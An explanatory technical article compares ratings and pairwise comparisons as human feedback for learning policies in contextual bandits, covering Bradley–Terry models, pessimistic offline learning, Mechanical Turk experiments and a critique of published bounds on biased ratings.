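# Learning policies from human preferences in contextual bandits: when comparisons beat ratings

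## Two ways to ask for human feedback

Learning from human feedback is a branch of machine learning in which people judge a system's outputs and an algorithm adjusts the system so that later outputs get better judgements. Developers use it when nobody can write down a formula for good behaviour. They can score a chess program by whether it wins, but they have no such measure for an assistant that answers questions in ordinary language, so people have to judge its answers.

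People can give feedback in two forms. A *rating* is a score for one output (some papers call this cardinal or reward feedback). A *comparison* says which of two outputs is better (ordinal, preference or dueling feedback). Comparisons became the usual choice for training language models. In *Provable Benefits of Policy Learning from Human Preferences in Contextual Bandit Problems*, Ji, Wang and colleagues (2023) looked for a theoretical reason in a simplified setting, the contextual bandit.

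### An assistant with three replies

Suppose a user asks an assistant how to get red wine out of a wool rug, and the assistant has three possible replies. Reply A gives the right steps in order. Reply B gives the same steps but buries them in a long paragraph. Reply C recommends scrubbing with hot water, which sets the stain. The developer can show a rater one reply and ask for a score between 0 and 1, or show two replies and ask which is better.

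*Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Liu, Shi and Sun, 2026) reproduces a real comparison from PRISM, a dataset of people's judgements on language models. A user asked who the South African president was. One model answered "Jacob Zuma", while another named Cyril Ramaphosa and warned that political positions can change. The rater preferred the second answer.

The user's message is the *context* s, and each possible reply is an *action* a. Every reply has a *true reward* r(s, a), the quality that the developer wants but nobody observes directly. In this example, the true rewards of A, B and C are 0.8, 0.6 and 0.1. A *policy* π is a rule that gives a probability to each reply for every message. If the assistant sends A 50% of the time, B 30% and C 20%, its expected reward on this message is 0.60. The best policy, π⋆, always sends A here, for an expected reward of 0.80.

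A *contextual bandit* is a one-step decision problem in which a learner sees a context, chooses an action, and gets a reward that depends on both. "Bandit" comes from the slot machine, or one-armed bandit, because a gambler learns about a machine only by playing it. In the standard version, as *OLIVIA* (2026) defines it, the learner likewise sees only the reward of the action it chose.

In *offline learning*, the developer trains a policy on a fixed set of past judgements. In *online learning*, the assistant gathers judgements as it goes and decides which replies to try next, so it has to balance trying uncertain replies against sending the ones that already look good. *Statistical Foundations of Reinforcement Learning* (Chen, Chi and colleagues, 2026) applies this distinction to language models, where offline training uses preference data already collected and online training adds new comparisons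 during the process.

Each mode has its own measure of failure. For offline learning it is *suboptimality*, the expected reward that the finished policy loses against the best one:

SubOpt(π) = average over messages s of [ r(s, π⋆(s)) − expected r(s, a) when π picks a ]

The policy above loses 0.20 on the wine message. If a quarter of messages are like this one and the policy loses 0.04 on each of the rest, its suboptimality is 0.25 × 0.20 + 0.75 × 0.04 = 0.08.

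For online learning the measure is *regret*, the same kind of loss added up over every round, experiments included. A learner with ratings that sends B adds 0.2 to its regret. A learner with comparisons has to show two replies at once, and its regret can be defined in two ways. Ben Yahmed, Abeille and Calauzènes (2026), in *On the Complexity of Preference-Based Bandits*, define average regret as the best reward minus the mean of the two replies' rewards, and weak regret as the best reward minus the better of the two. Showing B and C together adds 0.45 to average regret and 0.2 to weak regret. Under either definition, a learner makes progress if its total regret grows more slowly than the number of rounds, because the loss per round then shrinks towards zero.

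### Treating a whole reply as one action

Language models produce text one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time, but a whole reply can also be treated as a single decision. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) describes replies both ways. In the token-by-token description, the state is the message plus the text so far, each action adds one token, and a reward arrives only at the end. The bandit description has one message, one reply and one reward. Adding a token has a completely predictable result, so the learner doesn't have to discover how its actions change the state, and the bandit description allows simpler training methods.

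The simplification is older than today's chatbots. *One Framework to Rule Them All* (2025) traces it to interactive machine translation, where researchers treated a full translated sentence as one action. More generally, the paper states that a reinforcement-learning problem reduces to a contextual bandit when actions don't affect what comes next. For an assistant, this means treating messages as independent draws from a population of users, as Liu and colleagues do.

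One drawback is that the number of actions grows exponentially with the length of the reply, as *REBEL* (2024) observes. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens there are about 10^470 possible replies of 100 tokens, so hardly any long reply appears twice in a dataset. Theorists get around this by assuming either a short list of contexts and actions, as Ji and colleagues do, or a reward that is a simple function, often a linear one, of numerical features of the message and the reply. Practical training also adds a penalty for moving too far from the model's starting behaviour. The definition of suboptimality above ignores that penalty, but *Greedy Sampling Is Provably Efficient for RLHF* (2025) includes it in the bandit problem.

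More seriously, the rater doesn't see the rest of the conversation. Suppose the user never mentioned that the rug is wool. The best reply might then be a question about the material, but a rater who sees only that question next to a confident list of steps may well prefer the list. In *Multi-turn Reinforcement Learning from Preference Human Feedback*, Lang, Calandriello and colleagues (2024) argue against judging single turns because a rater can hardly tell whether a clarifying question was the better reply without seeing the user's answer and how the assistant uses it.

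In *CollabLLM*, Wu, Galley and colleagues (2025) trained models on an estimate of how the whole conversation would turn out, made by simulating the user's later messages. In a study where 201 people wrote documents with an assistant's help, satisfaction was 17.6% higher than with models without this training, and people spent 10.4% less time. *MultiScale Contextual Bandits for Long Term Objectives* (2025) found in simulated five-turn conversations that optimising each reply separately could make the whole conversation worse, though a language model played the users and did the scoring.

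The one-step picture fits agents that search the web, run code and act over many steps even less well. *The Landscape of Agentic Reinforcement Learning for LLMs* (Zhang, Geng et al., 2025) describes preference training as a decision problem with exactly one step, and agent training as a problem with many steps in which the model sees only part of its surroundings. The contextual bandit is therefore a fair model of preference training but a poor one of agent training.

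### The Bradley–Terry model

In the simplest account, a rating is the true reward plus some random error. A comparison needs one more assumption, because something has to connect two rewards to one choice. Most of the literature uses the *Bradley–Terry model*, which dates from 1952. It gives the chance that a rater prefers reply a to reply a′ for message s as

P(a preferred to a′) = exp(r(s, a)) / [exp(r(s, a)) + exp(r(s, a′))] = Λ(r(s, a) − r(s, a′))

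where Λ(z) = 1 / (1 + exp(−z)) is the logistic function. A function that turns a reward difference into a probability in this way is a *link function*.

Replies A and B differ in reward by 0.2, so the probability that a rater prefers A is 1/(1 + exp(−0.2)), or about 0.55. About 45 of every 100 raters would pick B, even though A is better by construction. A and C differ by 0.7, which gives a probability of about 0.67, so a third of raters would choose the reply that ruins the rug. That seems like too many, and the cause is the narrow range of rewards. In this model, the difference in reward determines how consistently people choose, and if all rewards lie between 0 and 1, no reply can win more than about 73% of its comparisons against another. Near-unanimous choices require larger differences, such as a gap of 5, which gives a probability above 0.99.

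The model also assumes that a single reward function stands behind everybody's choices, so that disagreement between raters counts as noise.

Because only the difference enters the formula, comparisons leave the overall level of the rewards undetermined. Add 10 to the reward of every reply to the wine message, and the values become 10.8, 10.6 and 10.1. A still leads B by 0.2, and raters still choose A with probability 0.55. In symbols, for any constant c(s),

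[r(s, a) + c(s)] − [r(s, a′) + c(s)] = r(s, a) − r(s, a′)

Chen and colleagues stress that the constant can differ from message to message. So no number of comparisons can show whether the three replies are all excellent or all poor. This doesn't affect the choice among them. A is still the best reply, and the suboptimality stays the same because the learned policy and the best policy both gain c(s). It would matter to a developer who wanted to know when the assistant should pass a message to a human expert, unless "pass it on" were one of the options that raters compare.

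### Pessimism

An offline learner must work with the replies in its dataset, some of which may be rare. Suppose raters have scored reply A a thousand times and reply C once. Let A now be worth 1 and C worth 0, and let each rating have a normally distributed error with standard deviation 1. The average of A's ratings will be very close to 1. C's average is a single rating, which will exceed A's average by chance about 16% of the time. When that happens, a learner that picks the reply with the highest average will choose C.

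Chen and colleagues prove that more ratings of A do not fix this. In this set-up, the expected loss never falls below 0.075 as long as C keeps its one rating. The problem gets worse with more rare replies. *Bridging Offline Reinforcement Learning and Imitation Learning* (Rashidinejad, Zhu and colleagues, 2021) uses an example with poor actions that succeed one time in four. If the dataset holds ten such replies, each judged once, the chance that at least one has a perfect record is about 94%.

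*Pessimism* is the standard remedy. The learner subtracts a penalty from each reply's average rating, with a larger penalty for replies that have fewer ratings, and picks the reply with the highest result. In Chen and colleagues' version, the penalty is √(2 ln(4K/δ)/n), where K is the number of replies, n is the number of ratings for the reply, and δ is the chance of failure that the developer will accept. With two replies and δ = 0.05, the penalty is about 0.10 for A and 3.19 for C. The learner would now choose C only if its single rating came out above 4, which happens about twice in 100,000 tries.

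An online learner typically does the opposite and adds a bonus to rarely tried replies, because if it overestimates a reply, trying it will soon produce data that corrects the estimate. An offline learner gets no such data. Pessimism guards against bad cases, so it need not be best on average. In the simulations of *On-Policy and Off-Policy Learning for Large Action Spaces* (2026), which averaged over many problems drawn from a known distribution, the learner that chose the reply with the highest estimate did better than the pessimistic one.

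### Upper and lower bounds

Most of the theorems about ratings and comparisons are bounds on *sample complexity*, which is the number of judgements a learner needs to bring its suboptimality below a target ε with high probability. An *upper bound* guarantees that a particular method will reach the target with at most a given number of judgements on every problem that meets the theorem's assumptions. A *lower bound* shows that for every possible method, there is some problem meeting the assumptions on which that method needs at least a given number of judgements.

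Rashidinejad and colleagues proved one of each for offline contextual bandits with direct rewards. Let S be the number of contexts (at least two), N the number of samples, and C a measure of *coverage*, meaning how well the dataset includes the actions that the best policy would take. C equals 1 when the data contain only those actions, in the right proportions, and it rises as they become rarer. The suboptimality of the pessimistic method is then at most of the order of

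√(S(C − 1)/N) + S/N

and no method can improve on this expression in the worst case, apart from constants and logarithms. The S/N part comes from messages for which the dataset never shows the best reply at all. When an upper and a lower bound match like this, the question of how the error shrinks with more data is closed.

For 100 kinds of message and a dataset in which half the replies to each are the best one (so C = 2), the formula suggests roughly 10,000 samples for a suboptimality of 0.1 and about 40,000 for 0.05. These figures show how the need for data grows, but not how much data to collect, because the penalty in the method that Rashidinejad and colleagues analysed has a factor of 2,000 under its square root. At these sample sizes, that makes the penalty larger than the entire range of possible rewards.

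Showing that comparisons are better than ratings requires a lower bound for ratings that is higher than an upper bound for comparisons, with both bounds holding for the same problems. Two upper bounds are not enough, because the one for ratings might be loose. For example, if one theorem gives an upper bound of 10,000 ratings and another gives an upper bound of 5,000 comparisons, a better method or a tighter proof might still reduce the first number to 1,000.

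It seems unlikely that a learner could find a good policy faster from choices than from scores, because scores seem to carry more information. Given a rater's scores for replies A and B, a learner can work out which reply the rater prefers and by how much, but it can't recover the scores from the choice alone.

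## How much a rating or a comparison tells the learner

The intuition that scores carry more information than choices has a formal version based on the data-processing inequality. This is the theorem in information theory that processing data cannot increase how much the data reveal about an unknown quantity.

### The data-processing argument

A learner could reduce every pair of scores in a dataset to a comparison and then run any method designed for comparisons. So whatever a learner can achieve with comparisons, it can also achieve with ratings, by throwing part of them away. The full argument has three premises:

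1. A learner can turn any two ratings into a comparison.
2. Processing data cannot add information about the true rewards.
3. Comparisons made from ratings are as reliable as the ones people give when asked to compare.

If all three hold, comparisons can never beat the ratings they could have been computed from. Nobody disputes the first two (ties need a coin flip). The third is an assumption about people, and it fails if they compare two things without first scoring each one.

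In the wine example, reply A has a true reward of 0.8 and reply B has 0.6. Suppose each score has an independent, normally distributed error with standard deviation 0.3. The difference between the two scores then has an error with standard deviation √2 × 0.3, or about 0.42. A gets the higher score with probability Φ(0.2/0.42), about 0.68, where Φ(z) is the chance that a standard normal variable falls below z. A rater who sees the replies side by side can notice that both give the same steps and that A's are easier to follow, without deciding how many points either deserves. If the error in judging the difference directly has a standard deviation of 0.2, the rater picks A with probability Φ(1), about 0.84. Processing the separate scores can't recover this extra accuracy, because they don't contain the information it depends on.

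The argument also matches one comparison with *two* ratings. This is fair if the main expense is the time spent reading the replies, but not if the developer pays for each judgement.

### Seven tasks on Mechanical Turk

In *When is it Better to Compare than to Score?*, Shah, Parekh and colleagues (2014) tested whether people compare items by first scoring each one. They ran seven experiments on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid jobs, with 100 people in each, and paid 20 cents per task. They randomly gave each person one of two versions. One version asked for numbers, such as the distance between two cities. The other showed the same questions in pairs and asked which had the larger answer.

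The researchers then converted each person's numerical answers to consecutive questions into comparisons and counted how often the order was wrong. A tie counted as half an error. Advertising taglines and the relevance of search results have no correct answer, so for those two tasks they counted how often people disagreed with one another.

*Estimation from Pairwise Comparisons* (Shah, Balakrishnan and colleagues, 2015), a later version of the work, revised several of the figures, and Shah and colleagues' 2016 journal version kept the changes. The table gives the revised figures, with the 2014 figure in brackets where it differs. Times are medians for a whole task.

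| Task | Error, comparing | Error, scoring | Seconds, comparing | Seconds, scoring |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Areas of circles | 6% | 17% (18%) | 98 | 181 |
| Ages from photographs | 13% | 17% | 31 | 70 |
| Distances between cities | 17% | 20% (46%) | 84 | 144 (305) |
| Spelling mistakes in a paragraph | 40% | 42% (46%) | 316 (144) | 525 |
| Pitch of piano notes | 20% | 29% (31%) | 66 | 134 |
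| Taglines for a product | 44% (29%) | 42% (31%) | 251 | 342 |
| Relevance of image search results | 31% (22%) | 35% (27%) | 105 | 185 |

The revision weakens the case for comparisons. In 2014, comparisons had lower error than ratings in all seven tasks, most strikingly for city distances, where the error was 17% for comparisons and 46% for ratings. After the revision, comparisons have lower error in six tasks, and their advantage for city distances is three points. With about fifty people in each version, gaps of two or three points could be chance. The gaps for circles and piano notes are much less likely to be chance, so for those tasks at least, people who compare two items are doing something other than scoring each one and subtracting.

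Of the seven tasks, the tagline task is probably the most similar to judging an assistant's replies, and comparing had no advantage over rating in it. But disagreement is a poor measure of error in that task, since two careful people may like different taglines.

### From raw answers to final estimates

A score can carry more information than a choice, so a lower error rate per answer doesn't guarantee a better result. Shah and colleagues therefore estimated the true quantities from each kind of data in the three tasks that allowed it. They drew five people at random from each group, fitted a statistical model to their answers, and repeated this 100 times.

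After rescaling, the average squared error per item for city distances was 0.168 with comparisons and 0.330 with scores. For piano notes it was 0.444 with comparisons and 0.508 with scores. For spelling mistakes, scores had a slightly lower error (0.350, against 0.358 for comparisons), but single runs varied far more than that difference, with standard deviations of 0.12 for comparisons and 0.21 for scores. The researchers interpreted these results to mean that comparisons give better estimates when their noise is low enough relative to that of scores, and that it was not low enough in the spelling task.

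Comparisons also recovered the order of the items better than ratings did in all three tasks, as measured by Kendall's tau, which is the share of pairs in the right order minus the share in the wrong order. Tau was 0.277 for comparisons and 0.129 for ratings on spelling, 0.547 and 0.085 on distances, and 0.513 and 0.304 on piano notes.

The distance result is hard to rely on. A tau of 0.085 means that the estimates from scores put only about 54% of pairs in the right order. That fits the original 46% error rate well but fits poorly with the revised rate, under which individuals got 80% of consecutive pairs right. Yet the 2016 version has the same average estimates as the 2014 paper. Perhaps the consecutive pairs were unusually easy, or the estimates come from data that the researchers later corrected.

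*Enhancing collective estimates by aggregating cardinal and ordinal inputs* reports a later experiment in which 300 people ranked images by how many dots they contained and also estimated the number of dots. Combining the numerical estimates sometimes produced a more accurate order than combining the rankings did. Asking people for both kinds of answer improved both kinds of estimate.

### A theorem about noise

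To find out in general when comparisons beat ratings, Shah and colleagues modeled d items, each with an unknown quality between −B and B. A rating is an item's quality plus a normal error with standard deviation σ_c. In a comparison, the person perceives the difference between two items' qualities plus a normal error with standard deviation σ_o, and reports only which item seems better. The person therefore prefers item i to item j with probability Φ((quality of i − quality of j)/σ_o). This is the *Thurstone model*, introduced in 1927, which differs from the Bradley–Terry model only in using Φ instead of the logistic function as its link function.

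The theorem concerns the *minimax error*, which is the error of the best possible method on the problem that is worst for it. Here the error is the expected squared error per item, and the n labels are spread evenly over all items or all pairs. When n is large enough, the minimax errors are

ratings: σ_c² · d/n

comparisons: between 0.0008v · σ_o² · d/n and (5/v²) · σ_o² · d/n

where v = Φ(2B/σ_o) · (1 − Φ(2B/σ_o)).

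Both errors are proportional to d/n, so twice as many items need twice as many labels of either kind. The choice between ratings and comparisons therefore depends only on σ_c, σ_o and B. This is not obvious, because a comparison yields a single bit, and one might expect its disadvantage to grow as a learner tries to estimate many qualities precisely.

It doesn't grow, because many comparisons together show the size of a gap. If one option beats another in 58 of every 100 comparisons, the gap must be about 0.2σ_o, and more comparisons make that estimate more precise, just as more ratings do for an average. This is possible only because people are sometimes wrong. If they never were, the better option would win every time, whether it was slightly better or far better. For the same reason, with comparisons, though not with ratings, the upper limit on the error rises steeply with B/σ_o, and the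 2015 version shows that the minimax error is unbounded unless B is bounded.

Shah and colleagues suggested that the developer first collect a few ratings and comparisons on questions with known answers, estimate the two noise levels, and then use the theorem to choose. The theorem's constants make this unworkable. With B = 1 and σ_o = 1, v is about 0.022, and the constants for comparisons are about 0.00002 and 10,000. The theorem then can't guarantee that comparisons are better unless σ_c is above 100, on a quality scale only 2 wide, or that ratings are better unless σ_c is below about 0.004. Any realistic noise level falls in between. A narrower range of qualities helps, but v can never exceed 1/4, and even at that limit the constants are 0.0002 and 80.

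The 2015 version covers a wider family of models, including Bradley–Terry, but does not narrow the gap. Its theorems leave the constants unspecified, though the lower constant can be worked out from the proof. For B = σ_o = 1 and many items, it is about 0.0000007, less than a twentieth of the 2014 value. Both the 2015 and 2016 versions leave the exact boundary between ratings and comparisons to future work.

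The simulations in those papers give a better idea of the true size. With B and σ_o both equal to 1, the error from comparisons was between 0 and 9 times d/n per item. Comparisons would therefore have beaten ratings in those simulations once σ_c exceeded about 3, and perhaps at much lower values.

Lee and Courtade (2021), in *Minimax Bounds for Generalized Pairwise Comparisons*, proved tighter lower bounds than Shah and colleagues in every case. They also confirmed one direction of that group's conjecture about how the error depends on the choice of pairs. But for comparisons, their upper and lower bounds still agree only up to constant factors, and the threshold at which comparisons beat ratings depends on those constants.

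### A threshold for two replies

A simpler calculation gives a usable threshold, but it covers a narrower case. Suppose the true rewards of two replies, A and B, differ by a small amount Δ, and the learner has many labels. The calculation compares how precisely the learner can estimate Δ from ratings and from comparisons.

With n ratings, half for each reply, each average has variance 2σ_c²/n. The difference between the averages has variance

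4σ_c²/n.

With n comparisons, the learner sees how often A wins. The probability of a win is close to 1/2, so the observed share of wins has variance of about 1/(4n). To convert this into a variance for Δ, divide it by the square of the rate at which the winning probability changes with Δ. Near Δ = 0 that rate is 1/(σ_o√(2π)), which gives

πσ_o²/(2n).

Dividing the first variance by the second shows how many ratings one comparison replaces:

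value of one comparison = (8/π) · (σ_c/σ_o)² ≈ 2.55 · (σ_c/σ_o)² ratings.

Label for label, comparisons are better when σ_o is less than about 1.60σ_c.

When a rater compares two replies by privately scoring both and naming the higher, the error variances of the two scores add, so σ_o² = 2σ_c², and one comparison is worth 4/π, or about 1.27, ratings. This is consistent with the data-processing argument, because the rater forms two private ratings to produce each comparison. Per reply read, the comparison is worth 2/π, or about 0.64, of a rating, so naming only the higher score discards 36% of the information the two scores contain about Δ.

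Per reply read, comparisons tell the learner more than ratings only if σ_o is below about 1.13σ_c, so people must compare replies more accurately than they would by privately scoring each one. The Mechanical Turk error rates allow a rough check. If all pairs in a task had the same gap Δ, the error rate would be Φ(−Δ/σ_o) for direct comparisons and Φ(−Δ/(√2σ_c)) for comparisons converted from scores, so the two rates determine σ_o/σ_c. From the revised figures, this ratio is about 0.87 for circles, 0.93 for piano notes, 1.13 for spelling, 1.20 for ages and 1.25 for distances. All five are below 1.60, but only circles and piano notes are clearly below 1.13. These are loose estimates, because the pairs in each task had different gaps and people who give round numbers produce ties.

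The threshold concerns how precisely Δ is estimated, but a policy only needs to know which reply is better. For that purpose, the result still holds fairly well when the gap is larger. If a rater who scores privately picks the worse reply 6% of the time, one comparison is still worth about 1.23 ratings, measured by how fast the chance of a wrong final choice falls as labels accumulate. A more serious restriction is that the errors must average to zero. If raters systematically inflate the scores of some replies, collecting more ratings doesn't remove the bias.

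### Three or more replies

When there are more than two replies, a rating becomes more useful because the learner can reuse it. A rating of reply A helps the learner compare A with every other reply, while a comparison of A with B gives no direct information about a third reply, C.

An analogy with electrical circuits describes the precision of comparisons in this case. Each reply is a terminal, and each compared pair is a wire between two terminals, which conducts better the more often people have compared that pair and the more each comparison reveals. The variance of the estimated difference between two replies is approximately the *effective resistance* between their terminals, meaning the resistance of the single wire that could replace the whole network between them. *Bradley-Terry model under general comparison graphs* (Han, Luo and Xu, 2026) proves a version of this for the Bradley–Terry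 model when the number of items is large. If the network as a whole is well enough connected, the estimated difference for any chosen pair approaches a normal distribution whose variance is the effective resistance. Earlier results of this kind required people to compare all items about equally often.

The same calculation works for Thurstone noise. With d replies, small gaps and every pair compared equally often, one comparison is worth

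(4/π) · d/(d − 1) · (σ_c/σ_o)² ratings.

For two replies, this is the earlier formula. If the rater scores privately, the value is 1.27 with two replies, 0.95 with three, and about 0.64 with many. So in the wine example, which has three replies, a comparison is slightly less useful than a rating, even per label, when the rater scores privately. With many replies, comparisons are more useful than ratings per label only if σ_o is below 1.13σ_c, which is also the limit for two replies when usefulness is counted per reply read.

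How much the learner can learn from comparisons also depends heavily on which pairs people compare. Suppose that under the Bradley–Terry model, raters compare A with B 100 times and B with C 100 times, but never A with C. The learner can still estimate the gap of 0.7 between A and C by adding the other two estimated gaps, but their variances add too, so the estimate has a standard deviation of about 0.29. If the raters had compared A with C all 200 times, the standard deviation would have been about 0.15.

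Estimates are less accurate when people compare items in a long chain, each only with its neighbours. Shah and colleagues showed that with d items and n comparisons, the total squared error of a chain grows at least as fast as d³/n. The error grows as d²/n if people compare all pairs, or if they compare every item with one common reference item. The researchers also tested five ways of choosing which items to compare on Mechanical Turk, with 140 people for each of three tasks. Comparing all pairs gave the lowest error and the chain gave the highest.

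### Labels, replies and seconds

The most useful unit of cost is usually the rater's time, which lies somewhere between counting labels and counting replies read. For two replies with a small gap, comparisons are the better purchase when

(8/π) · (σ_c/σ_o)² > (time for one comparison) / (time for one rating).

Suppose that, after reading, scoring a reply takes 10 seconds and choosing between two replies takes 5. If each reply takes 60 seconds to read, a rating takes 70 seconds and a comparison takes 125, which is 1.79 times as long. A comparison made by private scoring gives the learner only as much information as 1.27 ratings, so ratings are the better choice unless σ_o is below about 1.19σ_c. If each reply takes 2 seconds to read, a rating takes 12 seconds and a comparison takes 9. Comparisons are then the better choice for any σ_o up to about 1.84σ_c, even if they are considerably noisier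 than private scoring would make them.

On Mechanical Turk, the comparing version of a task took between 44% and 73% as long as the scoring version. These times are for whole tasks, though, and pairing up the questions can reduce the number of answers. If the ten photographs in the age task appeared as five pairs, for instance, people spent 6.2 seconds on each comparison and 7 seconds on each score, so a comparison was only slightly quicker. But at the rough noise ratio of 1.20, one comparison of ages was worth about 1.8 ratings, so comparisons would still have given about twice as much information per second.

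## Biased and irregular ratings

The calculations so far have treated a rating as the true reward plus a normally distributed error with mean zero. Ji and colleagues dropped both assumptions. In their model, people may use the rating scale unevenly, for instance by marking mediocre replies too harshly, and may occasionally give a score that is far from the true reward. Ji and colleagues argue that uneven scoring slows learning and that these large errors can prevent the learner from finding a good policy.

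### The rating model

A person who rates action a in context s reports the number

h(r(s, a), ε)

where ε is a normally distributed error with mean zero and standard deviation σ, and h is a function that the learner doesn't know. Averaging over the error gives the *rating bias function* h̄(r), which is the mean rating of an action whose true reward is r. The model has three conditions:

1. h̄ is strictly increasing, so a better action always has a higher average rating.
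2. The noise is symmetric, so a rating is as likely to exceed its average by a given amount as to fall short by that amount.
3. There are constants C₁ and C₂ such that h̄⁻¹(u) − h̄⁻¹(v) ≤ C₁ · h̄⁻¹(u − v) for any two average ratings u ≥ v, and h̄(x) − h̄(y) ≤ C₂ · h̄(x − y) for any two rewards x ≥ y.

In Condition 3, the inequality with C₁ prevents h̄ from being much flatter anywhere than it is near a reward of zero, and the inequality with C₂ prevents it from being much steeper.

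The running example in the paper is

h(r, ε) = r² + r² · ε|ε|

where ε|ε| is the square of the error with its sign kept, which makes the noise symmetric. The average rating is then h̄(r) = r². In the wine example, replies A, B and C have true rewards of 0.8, 0.6 and 0.1, so their average ratings would be 0.64, 0.36 and 0.01. The order is right, but the raters are too hard on everything below perfection, and hardest on the middle of the scale.

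The noise may be a polynomial of the normal error, and its degree q determines how often a rating is very wrong. With q = 1, the noise is normal, and about one rating in 3.5 million is more than five standard deviations above its average. With noise of the form ε|ε|, which has q = 2, about one in 600 is.

### The additive model

Earlier work on rating data often used a simpler model in which bias is a number added to the true quality. Li, Bampis and colleagues (2020), in *A Simple Model for Subject Behavior in Subjective Experiments*, studied people who score the quality of video. They write each score as

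true quality of the item + bias of the rater + noise

where the noise is normal and some raters are noisier than others. *Notation for Subject Answer Analysis* (2019) lists a 2014 publication with the same kind of bias term, and a 2015 extension that also lets some items attract noisier scores than others.

In this model, each rater has a bias that moves all of their scores up or down by the same amount, so it can't change how they rank the videos. A bias that all raters share can't be detected, because the scores would look the same if every rater were 0.1 more generous and every video 0.1 worse. Li and colleagues therefore fix the average bias at zero.

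A bias that depends on the action can change the order of the replies, and Ji and colleagues present the additive model with this kind of bias. Suppose length impresses raters, so they add 0.3 to the score of reply B, the long paragraph. B's average then rises from 0.6 to 0.9, above A's 0.8. More ratings or a cleverer method would not help, because the ratings would look the same if B really were better.

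Condition 1 excludes this case, which makes the learning problem solvable. But it relies on a strong assumption that raters, even though they may misjudge how good a reply is, correctly judge on average which of two replies is better. The theory therefore doesn't cover raters who favor replies for being long or flattering.

### The pessimistic algorithm

The learner that Ji and colleagues study is the standard pessimistic one, usually called LCB, for *lower confidence bound*. Its inputs are n ratings and an acceptable probability of failure δ. For each context s and action a, it goes through four steps:

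1. Count the ratings of a in s. Call this number m.
2. Average them.
3. Subtract the penalty c · √(V² ln(SA/δ)/m).
4. If the result is negative, replace it with zero.

Then, in each context, it chooses the action with the highest result.

In the penalty, V² is an upper bound on the variance of a rating, S and A are the numbers of contexts and actions, and c is a constant. The learner needs only a rough value for V². The penalty includes a logarithm because the lower estimates must hold for all SA context-action pairs at once, and with more pairs, there are more chances for one to look good by luck.

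For the wine message, with its three replies, setting c = 1, V = 0.3 and δ = 0.05 gives a penalty of about 0.61/√m. If A has 100 ratings that average 0.79 and B has four that average 0.95, the lower estimates are 0.73 for A and 0.65 for B. C has no ratings, so its penalty is infinite and step 4 gives it zero. The algorithm chooses A, although B has the higher average.

LCB estimates h̄(r) rather than r, without trying to correct the bias. It can still find the best action because h̄ is increasing. The bias would be harmless with unlimited ratings, but with a limited number, finding the best action depends on how large the gap between two average ratings is compared with the noise, and the bias can shrink that gap.

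### How bias can slow learning

Two theorems describe the cost. Theorem 2 is a lower bound for LCB when the dataset covers every action equally often. For any large enough n, there is a problem on which the expected suboptimality is at least a constant times

h̄⁻¹(V/√n).

Theorem 3 is an upper bound under weaker coverage, where the dataset only has to include the actions that the best policy takes. The learner must know the distribution of the noise and use a larger penalty, with (ln(SA/δ))^q in place of ln(SA/δ). With probability at least 1 − δ, its suboptimality is then at most a constant times the average, over contexts, of

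h̄⁻¹(√(V² (ln(SA/δ))^q / (n·d)))

where d is the share of the dataset that consists of the best action in that context.

Apart from logarithms and constants, both formulas have the same structure. After n ratings, the learner can estimate the average ratings to within about 1/√n, and the inverse of h̄ converts this uncertainty into a loss of true reward. Without bias, h̄⁻¹ leaves the uncertainty unchanged, so the loss shrinks like n^(−1/2). If h̄(r) = r², the inverse is the square root, and the loss shrinks like n^(−1/4). Corollaries 2 and 3 give this slower rate as a lower and an upper bound for the running example. To halve its loss, a learner needs four times as many ratings at the faster rate and 16 times as many at the slower one.

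A small calculation shows how this can happen. Let two actions have true rewards of 0 and g, and let each rating be r² + ε, with the same normal noise at every reward. The learner has n ratings, half for each action. The difference between the two average ratings has mean g² and standard deviation 2σ/√n, so the learner picks the worse action with probability

Φ(−g²√n/(2σ)).

Noise hides the rating gap g² when it is below about 2σ/√n. With σ = 0.5 and n = 10,000, this limit is 0.01, so reward gaps g below 0.1 are hard to detect. If the raters were unbiased, the rating gap would be g itself, and only reward gaps below 0.01 would be hard to detect. A learner could then detect a reward gap of 0.1 from 100 ratings as well as it can from 10,000 biased ones.

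The expected loss is g times the probability of a wrong choice. It is small when g is tiny, because each mistake loses only g, and when g is large, because mistakes are rare. The loss peaks at roughly 0.022, when g is about 0.07. Without bias, the peak is about 0.0017.

This limit applies to every method, since no test can tell which of the two actions is better more reliably than comparing their averages. But the lower bound in Theorem 2 covers only LCB, so it can't show that ratings are worse than comparisons.

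### A condition that rules out the slow rate

The calculation is sound, but its bias function doesn't meet all the conditions of Ji and colleagues' model. No function that meets them can produce the slow rate.

The reason is the steepness limit in Condition 3. Divide the range of rewards, from 0 to R, into N equal steps. Over each step, h̄ can rise by at most C₂ · h̄(R/N). Since h̄(0) must be 0 for the inverse to exist at small values, adding up the steps gives

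h̄(R) ≤ N · C₂ · h̄(R/N).

So if the reward shrinks by a factor of N, the average rating shrinks by a factor of at most C₂N. Near zero, h̄ therefore stays above some straight line through the origin, and its inverse stays below another such line. So h̄⁻¹(V/√n) is at most a constant times V/√n, which is the ordinary rate.

The function r² violates the steepness limit. With R = 1, the inequality requires 1 ≤ C₂/N, which is false when N > C₂. Ji and colleagues nevertheless state that their running example satisfies all three conditions.

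The same argument applied to the flatness limit gives a line on the other side. Together, the two limits keep the slope of h̄ between two positive constants over the whole range of rewards. Bias of this kind can still multiply the number of ratings the learner needs by a large factor, but that factor doesn't grow as the learner aims for greater precision. For example, if the slope is 1/10 everywhere and the noise stays the same, every gap between ratings is a tenth of the gap between rewards, and the learner needs 100 times as many ratings.

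The proof of Corollary 2 has a related fault. It uses two actions with rewards of 1/2 and 1/2 + σ/n^(1/4), and claims that LCB fails to distinguish them with a probability that doesn't shrink as n grows. But the average rating, r², is steep near 1/2. With σ = 1 and n = 10,000, the rewards are 0.5 and 0.6, and the average ratings are 0.25 and 0.36. If each action has 5,000 ratings, the difference between the two averages has a standard deviation of about 0.011. The gap of 0.11 is ten times that, so a learner would almost never choose the wrong action. The error comes from reusing the argument for Theorem 2, which relies on the steepness limit.

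The corollary still fails when the two rewards are lowered to 0 and g, at least for a learner that compares plain averages. In the running example, the noise is multiplied by r², so an action with reward 0 always gets a rating of 0, while the other action's average rating is almost certainly positive. More generally, the largest gap that noise can mask near a reward r is about √3 · σ² · r/√n, which is less than 0.01 for r = 0.5, σ = 1 and n = 10,000. The running example therefore has the ordinary rate at every level of reward.

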